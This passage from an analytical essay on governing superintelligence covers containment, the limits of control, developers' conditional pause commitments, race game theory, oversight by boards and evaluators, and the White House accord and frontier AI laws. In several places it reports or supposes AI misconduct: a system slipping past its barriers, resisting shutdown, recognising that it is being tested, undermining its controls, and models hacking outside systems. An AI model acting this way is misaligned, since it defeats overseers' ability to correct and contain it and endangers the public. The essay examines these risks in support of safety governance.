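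Even a perfect monitor would give people control only if they could act in time on what it detected. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures beforehand or as they happen, from oversight, which often detects and corrects them afterwards.

Suleyman puts containment before alignment, arguing that people can't steer a system they can't restrain. Containment means limiting what a system can reach and do. Its main advantage is that people can inspect a barrier more easily than a system's motives, and a good barrier limits the damage if they misjudge those motives. But deploying a system usually means giving it access to the world, and a superintelligent system with no access would be of little use. Even one that only answered questions would affect the world through people who acted on its answers.

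Containment is therefore most useful while developers are still testing a system. As they loosen containment, they need more evidence that the system is aligned. Suleyman and OpenAI disagree less than their different starting points suggest, because developers also have to monitor a contained system to learn whether they can safely let it out.

### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

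If controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle, no developer could ever meet OpenAI's condition, and the rule would amount to a permanent ban. One argument for impossibility builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A similar proof shows that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it would ever do something harmful. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the checker on its own code, did harm if the result was "safe", and did nothing if the result was "harmful". The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

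This proof is sound, but it implies less about superintelligence than it might seem to. It applies to all software, yet engineers still verify the programs that fly aircraft. They only need to show that one program is safe, not build a checker that works on every possible program, and they can design that program to be easy to analyse and reject it if they aren't sure. A developer could in principle do the same with AI, but it would be very hard with current methods, because AI is, as Pachocki puts it, "grown more than designed", and nobody fully understands how the resulting systems work.

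A more worrying argument is that people design the barriers, and a system much cleverer than they are would probably find a way past nearly any of them. MIRI's essay quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman considered requiring developers to use computers with no network connection and to have a person approve each round of self-improvement. He was not very optimistic that this would prevent anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link".

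Weaker parties do sometimes control stronger ones. Elected governments control armies that could easily overthrow them, mainly because most soldiers believe they should obey, which is a form of alignment. This example suggests that a superintelligence could be controlled only if it accepted control, so developers couldn't use control as a substitute for alignment.

OpenAI's November proposal would also limit how far AI may exceed people in ability, and would loosen that limit as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Better tools could help people keep up, but if those tools were AI, people would need reasons to trust them too.

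Even severe critics don't claim that control is impossible in principle. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", but they think governments could avert it with sufficiently aggressive policies. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks lasting human control is possible in theory, but argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that competition makes it almost impossible unless people take steps that nobody involved will like.

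Whether superintelligence can be controlled therefore remains unproven either way. A developer could accept that control is possible in theory and still have no evidence that it can control the system it has built.

### Whom a controlled system would obey

A developer could succeed at all this and still leave other people in danger, because a system that reliably obeys its developer will also obey a developer with bad intentions. Pachocki warns of an extreme concentration of power in a world where a few people with a large computer can do work that once took thousands of experts. Those experts could refuse to take part in something terrible or tell a journalist about it, but a perfectly obedient system would do neither.

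Value alignment might help here, because a system with good values would refuse to help its developer seize power. But a system that sometimes refuses its developer's orders is harder to control, and if its values turned out to be wrong, it might also refuse to shut down. One compromise would be to train a system to refuse harmful work but never to resist correction or shutdown. People could then stop it even if they couldn't make it do whatever they wanted. The developer could still retrain it to be more obedient, so somebody would also have to watch the developer.

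A safety case for superintelligence should therefore include claims about people as well as the system. Anthropic's recommendations on malicious insiders cover unauthorised changes to models, as well as internal tools that have weaker restrictions than public products. The company also plans to keep records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of misconduct by staff or by its models. It wants this search to detect training that departs from its published constitution for Claude, which could expose an employee who secretly trained a model to serve a private purpose. The search would offer less protection if the company's leaders misused the system, unless someone outside their authority could also see the records.

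## How the promise changes when competitors do not hold back

A developer that can't show its system is safe is supposed to wait, but its competitors may carry on. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy because of this problem. In 2023, it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay only in certain circumstances, depending on how far ahead it is and how careful its competitors are.

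### From a commitment to a recommendation

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could put those safeguards in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable feature and said that the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

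Anthropic's promise always had an exception. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its requirements if another developer had crossed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote, while *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said that Anthropic was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

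Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, the month it first put its third-level safeguards into effect, it stopped requiring that level's security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but both revisions made the policy easier to comply with.

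In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. For example, protecting a model's weights from a powerful state's hackers used to be a requirement at the higher of the policy's two research thresholds and is now a recommendation. The company kept its existing safeguards. It also began publishing Risk Reports and a safety roadmap, whose contents it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

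Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for it for about a year. He had worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023. He says they were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators something to copy and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's first post on the subject even suggested an exception for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, though a company using the exception was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

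Later versions have not restored the old commitment. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It added that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, even where the policy doesn't require a pause. Otherwise, the commitments about competitors in version 3.4, from July, are the same as in February.

### One model under two policies

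Suppose a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research by dramatically speeding up AI progress, while the company's defences against theft by a foreign state are still unfinished.

Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, the model would have needed those defences. Anthropic also expected to require an argument that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. If a safeguard wasn't ready, the company could use a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no such measure worked, it would take the model out of use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

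Anthropic had written these steps for its third security level, but this model would have needed at least the fourth, which Anthropic had not yet described in detail. It had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. This seems to mean that the model would have had to wait unless Anthropic used the exception in the footnote.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors:

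| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Wait for the safeguards | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models, or about to have them, are demonstrably safe | Wait for the safeguards | Delay until its own measures reduce risk at least as well as theirs |
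| A rival is known to be unsafe | Wait, or use the footnote to lower the requirements | No duty to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell | Wait for the safeguards | No duty to delay |

In the last two situations, Anthropic still has to carry out its own plans for security research, record-keeping and alignment tests, and report on the results. It must also make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor has adopted, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. But it doesn't have to delay a model while doing this.

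The last row is probably the most important, because companies know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" of its lead or "strong evidence" that its rivals are safe. Uncertainty about rivals was a reason to keep the safeguards under the old policy, but now Anthropic can continue despite it. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals didn't match them, to weaker ones, which it raises if rivals raise theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

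The duty to match safe rivals is also fragile, because it applies only if every rival is safe. If there were five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five would meet it would be 59% (0.9⁵). The duty that comes with a lead lasts only as long as the lead does. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed a year to finish its safeguards, its duty to wait would end within six months.

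The example became less hypothetical in November 2026, when Anthropic reported that it had met its research threshold. That finding concerned the overall pace of its research, while the commitments about competitors apply when the company has a model past the threshold or is about to have one. If they apply, Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead, because OpenAI has also said that AI is accelerating its research. Anthropic would also struggle to show that every rival had contained the risk, given the break-in at Hugging Face, so it is probably in one of the last two rows.

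### Marginal risk

A company in either of these rows can justify continuing on the basis of its marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to the risk already posed by other companies' models. If a rival already offers a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a second such model may make an attack only slightly more likely.

This reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose five companies each run a system that has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one company stopped, the risk would fall to about 7.8%, so each company can truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points. If all five continue for this reason, the risk stays at almost 10%, which perhaps none of them would have accepted alone.

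The marginal-risk argument works better for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist needs only one helpful model and will choose the least protected one, so a careful company may achieve little by restricting its own. With loss of control, each additional superintelligence is another chance for something to go wrong, even if another company already has a misaligned one. The argument also leaves out a company's effect on its rivals, who may hurry because it does.

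Anthropic has put some limits on its own use of the argument. It promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If it considers the risk from the industry high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' in its Risk Report and explain how this affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, must both approve the report.

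These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly. But they set no limit on total risk, so Anthropic could in principle describe a very dangerous situation accurately, obtain both approvals and continue.

### Similar clauses at other companies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company relax its requirements for a particular kind of risk if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim.

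OpenAI's clause is stricter in one respect than version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, because OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it has confirmed what a rival did. The clause also requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival, but if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that condition with only slightly better ones. The main protection is then the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

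A year before Anthropic's rewrite, the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. This condition drew much less criticism than Anthropic's change, probably because Google DeepMind had never been known for promising to pause.

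Meta's thresholds include a comparison with other models. Under its framework of February 2025, the company would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it couldn't reduce the risk enough. Taken literally, a model doesn't uniquely enable something that a competitor's model already makes possible. Meta would therefore not need an exception for careless rivals, because their releases could keep its own model from meeting the threshold.

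### When conditional promises can work

Whether "I'll hold back if you do" is a useful promise depends on what each company wants. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is how good the result is for company A, and the second is how good it is for company B. In the first table, racing always pays:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

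In this prisoner's dilemma, developer A gets more by racing whatever developer B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back.

A conditional promise doesn't solve this problem by itself, because A would gain by breaking it as soon as B held back. An outside authority could solve it by taking more than 1 point from anyone who raced. Fear of retaliation could also deter racing if the companies faced the same choice repeatedly. Breaking the promise gains A 1 point now, but if B then races forever, A loses 1 point in every later round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if A expects at least one more round on average. A company that believed the first superintelligence would settle the contest permanently might not expect another round.

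In the second table, each company prefers restraint if the other also restrains itself:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A company might see its choices this way if it thought that even the winner of a race would probably lose control of its system. If B holds back, A now does best to hold back too. A still prefers to race if B races, so the companies could end up racing just because they distrust each other. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. A conditional promise can work here, and often A needs only credible evidence that B is holding back.

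Karnofsky writes that Anthropic can't easily know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their internal models are. He thinks the benefits and downsides of Anthropic's commitments about competitors are both fairly small, and that solving the coordination problem would take a different kind of mechanism. Several of the 2026 proposals for limits on all developers are attempts to provide one.

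Karnofsky also strongly doubts that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a leader's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company thinks the danger is small, it may prefer a race even to a pause by everyone. It would then have no reason to agree to a mutual pause, and only regulation or a change of mind would hold it back. He doesn't name these companies, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

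Anthropic recommends that each developer protect its models against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, but says that developers within such a regime needn't treat each other as threats. This gives companies a practical reason to cooperate, because a wider agreement could make security cheaper, which would move their choices closer to the second table.

### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

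Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company added in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of when the argument might be right. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team gets 1 point if it wins with a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins with a safe AI, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

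If the teams know each other's skill, the most skilled team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the next team:

safety = lead ÷ e (up to a maximum of 1)

The leading developer is as careful as it can be without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut its own safety and overtake. It can therefore be more careful when its lead is larger, but must be less careful when there is more enmity between the developers.

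Suppose three companies have skills of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, and e is 0.5. If all three race, the leader is 0.1 ahead, and its AI has a 20% chance of being safe. If the second company drops out, the lead grows to 0.15 and the chance rises to 30%. If the leader drops out instead, the other two are only 0.05 apart, and the chance falls to 10%. But if the third company's skill were 0.5, the leader's departure would raise the chance to 60%, because the second company would be far enough ahead to have plenty of time to be careful.

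These percentages come from invented numbers, but they show that the effect of a pause depends on who pauses and how close the others are. A company in second place could make the world safer by pausing, because this would take pressure off the leader. Anthropic's argument is strongest for a leader with several close rivals. Yet its policy requires the most caution when Anthropic has a clear lead. This also makes sense, because the company can then slow down without losing first place.

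All the teams in the model are equally willing to take risks, but Anthropic believes that it is more careful than some of its rivals, and this is the difference it cares about most. If Anthropic is right, its leaving the race could do harm even if that reduced the pressure on everyone else. But any company can believe this about itself, so outsiders need evidence that a company is more careful before they accept this as a reason for it to continue.

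Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows its rivals are close has more reason to cut corners. Companies that make conditional promises should therefore find it more useful to show each other evidence of their safeguards than to reveal how strong their models are. It may be difficult to share that evidence without also revealing the models' capabilities.

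The claim that a company would lose its ability to do safety research is weaker. A developer that stopped building stronger models could still study its existing ones. But it might lose revenue, staff and influence over time, so a pause of several years would damage its research more than a pause of a few months.

A pause could also persuade others that the danger is real. GovAI thinks it would have been a credible signal and might have led to action on the collective problem. Karnofsky expects the opposite in the current political climate. He thinks a company could spend a long time unable to show that its model is safe but also unable to convince others that it is dangerous. If it paused during that time, people might think it was crying wolf. He also argues that the leader of a race is in the best position to offer a draw, and would lose that advantage by stopping.

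Karnofsky nevertheless thinks that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances. He has described them in a private document, so outsiders can't hold Anthropic to them, and he isn't confident that anyone could turn them into a good rule in advance. That doubt is a fair reason not to promise a pause in every case, but a weaker reason to promise none when rivals are careless, since a company could at least name a level of risk at which it would stop whatever its rivals did.

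### The charge of a broken promise

Anthropic defends the new policy partly by citing what it learned from the old one. In its announcement of version 3.0, it credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. Anthropic had also expected that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence on whether its models had crossed one was ambiguous. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial didn't show clearly that the risk was high.

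Governments had moved slowly, and the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that meeting its own highest standard for protecting a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's intent.

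Karnofsky adds that the old policy put "an enormous amount of pressure" on the people who assessed the risks to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because the company might have to pause alone if it had. He doesn't think that staff actually made unreasonable judgements, but this pressure is still one of the best arguments for the change. Airline pilots who may lose their licences if they report an illness have a similar reason to keep quiet. A company that no longer has to stop when it finds a danger can report it more honestly, although the report then has less effect on what the company does.

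The critics mostly object to how Anthropic presented the old policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting the change before it had to break the commitment. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He acknowledges the old footnote but describes it as a provision for emergencies. In his view, a company that will hold back only if everyone else does should say so from the start.

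Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, for example, rebuked a critic for doubting when Anthropic would pause and called the conditions "very clear". Hubinger later replied that he had meant only that the conditions were clearly stated, not that they would never change.

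Several people at Anthropic accept part of this criticism. Karnofsky says it was easy to get the impression that the company had made a binding commitment to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas, another employee, told critics that many statements from 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this reflected poor judgement. But Jared Kaplan said he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

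Kaplan's description is hard to accept. The company had told readers that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and had singled out the pause as its most notable part. The policy always allowed for revisions and exceptions, but a company can't fairly take credit for a firm promise and then cite those provisions when keeping it becomes difficult. The charge of a broken promise is therefore largely justified, even if changing the policy was the right decision. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

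GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund view the change more favourably, though they disliked it before studying it. They compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it in name but use the exception when the promise would otherwise require a pause, or drop it openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

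Williams and Freund also argue that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They suggest that it could make more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals. This suggestion is useful because a company can keep such a promise without falling far behind, and outsiders can check it more easily than a judgement about rivals.

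Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, which Mowshowitz quotes from *TIME*'s report on the change. He praised the new reports and roadmaps but feared that without a fixed point at which development stops, danger could grow slowly without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's disclosure in November did not automatically stop anything. Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required Anthropic either to have security against state-level thieves or to admit publicly that it was lowering its standards because of a rival.

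## Checks by boards, staff, auditors, regulators and courts

Under most of these policies, a developer's own executives decide whether a system is dangerous and whether to go ahead anyway. Other people can check these decisions, but few have both the information and the power to do it well. For example, directors may be able to halt a release but hear about it only afterwards, and an evaluator working inside the company may see the danger early but be unable to stop the release.

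### Who decides at Anthropic

Unless marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy gives the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer the final say and only requires them to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust promptly after approving a Risk Report.

Anthropic set up the Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, to elect a majority of its directors. The Trust could replace directors who neglected safety, and the new board could replace the chief executive, but this would be slow, and a model might have been in use for months by then. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust some quicker powers. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and the company has to brief it regularly. But the Trust has no veto over the policy itself, which the board can change after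 consulting the Trust.

Outside review also tends to come late, and the policy requires a full review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could appear 37 days after the board receives a report that the executives have already approved. Anthropic plans to work towards an earlier review. Reviewers may publish their disagreements and criticise the company's conduct, provided they don't reveal confidential information.

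An outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. Such checks can find lapses. In 2024, the company's own review found that it had finished a set of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. But a reviewer who looks only at procedure could pass a reckless decision that the company had documented properly. GovAI notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

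If someone shows that Anthropic broke its policy, the company must take corrective action. It must tell the board if the breach involves a material safety risk. Anthropic "may" also tell the public, and the policy sets no penalty for a breach.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's executives make routine decisions, but a committee of directors can overrule them. The committee's power comes partly from agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025.

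The two attorneys general had a say because OpenAI began as a charity, and they can make a charity keep to its purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In December 2024, it proposed to hand control of its business to a for-profit company. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general to stop this. It argued that the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to put its purpose before profit, and that the attorneys general could enforce this duty. Under the proposal, the for-profit company's directors would have had to consider shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders could have sued them over the balance between profit and public benefit.

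Under agreements OpenAI made in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't be a director of the business but may observe its board meetings.

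This is a clearer veto than any in Anthropic's policy. The committee could withhold a superintelligent system just because its members didn't trust the evidence. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business when OpenAI made the agreements, and the committee depends on staff for information. To prevent the break-in at Hugging Face in July, for example, the committee would have needed to know about an experiment with a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

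If OpenAI broke the agreements, the attorneys general could take it to court, but members of the public generally couldn't. They can only ask the attorneys general to act, as a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations did in May 2026. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition wanted California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal because of evidence from a trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and argued that the deal didn't adequately protect the nonprofit's mission.

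### Staff who raise concerns

Employees often see a problem before any director or regulator does. Anthropic lets its staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients and promises to protect them from retaliation. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop anyone raising safety concerns.

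Staff can use these channels well only if they know what the company has decided. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to show its unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. The July version of its policy promises the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to the others. A large group could still notice if the full reports were misleading, though it is smaller than before.

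Employees can warn their managers but usually can't make them act. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised the question of what happens to staff who work closely with outsiders. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the July break-in, Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, and Mikita Balesni had worked on alignment tests and monitoring models' reasoning.

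A week later, OpenAI said publicly that the three had committed a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also sent staff an internal memo.

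The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies at OpenAI. In it, they said that they had followed the working norms of the time and that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

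Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a genuine rule about confidential information and still enforce it more strictly against people whose work embarrasses it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI treated the three fairly without knowing what they shared. Their worry about their former colleagues seems justified either way, because employees who don't know which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an evaluator.

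California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, protects some of these conversations. It bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients, so an employee who took a concern to METR would have less protection under it than one who took it to the attorney general. If companies are going to rely on evaluators, legislators should consider adding them to the list.

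### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluation itself. However, the July break-in, which began during a test of unreleased models, supports its argument.

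Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is useful but overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor's regulator can order the bank to change, while an embedded evaluator can only report findings to the company and, where the agreement allows it, the public.

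Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic has a fair reason to want this power, since details of a weakness could help an attacker, but it could also use it to hide something embarrassing. A simple safeguard would be to let METR say publicly when it thinks a deletion has changed the meaning of its report.

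Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture doesn't fully meet this standard, because it and Anthropic announced a large business partnership in December 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it may still not want to upset a partner. METR has less to lose commercially, though it might lose its access.

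OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment, that of their successors, or the controls on them. They will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect it from a model's reasoning.

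Apollo Research's access is limited to an agreed scope, but OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because when evaluators report that they found no problems, readers need to know whether the evaluators could look where problems were most likely.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, a later and weaker commitment, and doesn't mention Altman's promise. He is right on the published terms, which give the assessors four months of restricted access rather than continuing access like an employee's. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still keep the promise.

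### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft did not sign.

In spite of its name, the accord isn't specifically about systems that surpass people. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as a new term for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the document calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks:

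1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

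None of these four layers makes release conditional on alignment or control. The accord calls for companies to monitor alignment and fix problems, but not to delay release until the problems are fixed. A company could find that a model was misaligned, report this to its board, start work on a fix and release the model before finishing it, without clearly breaking the accord.

The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

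Most of these checks already existed in some form. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that leading companies had internal controls before signing and that these controls had sometimes failed. The accord probably helps most by getting companies with weaker checks to accept outside auditors and independent board committees. It would be stronger if it required the auditors to publish their findings.

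### What the law requires

Three laws deal directly with the most advanced models. They are similar in many ways, but the European Union's comes closest to requiring developers to hold back an unsafe system.

| Law | Dates | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
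| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

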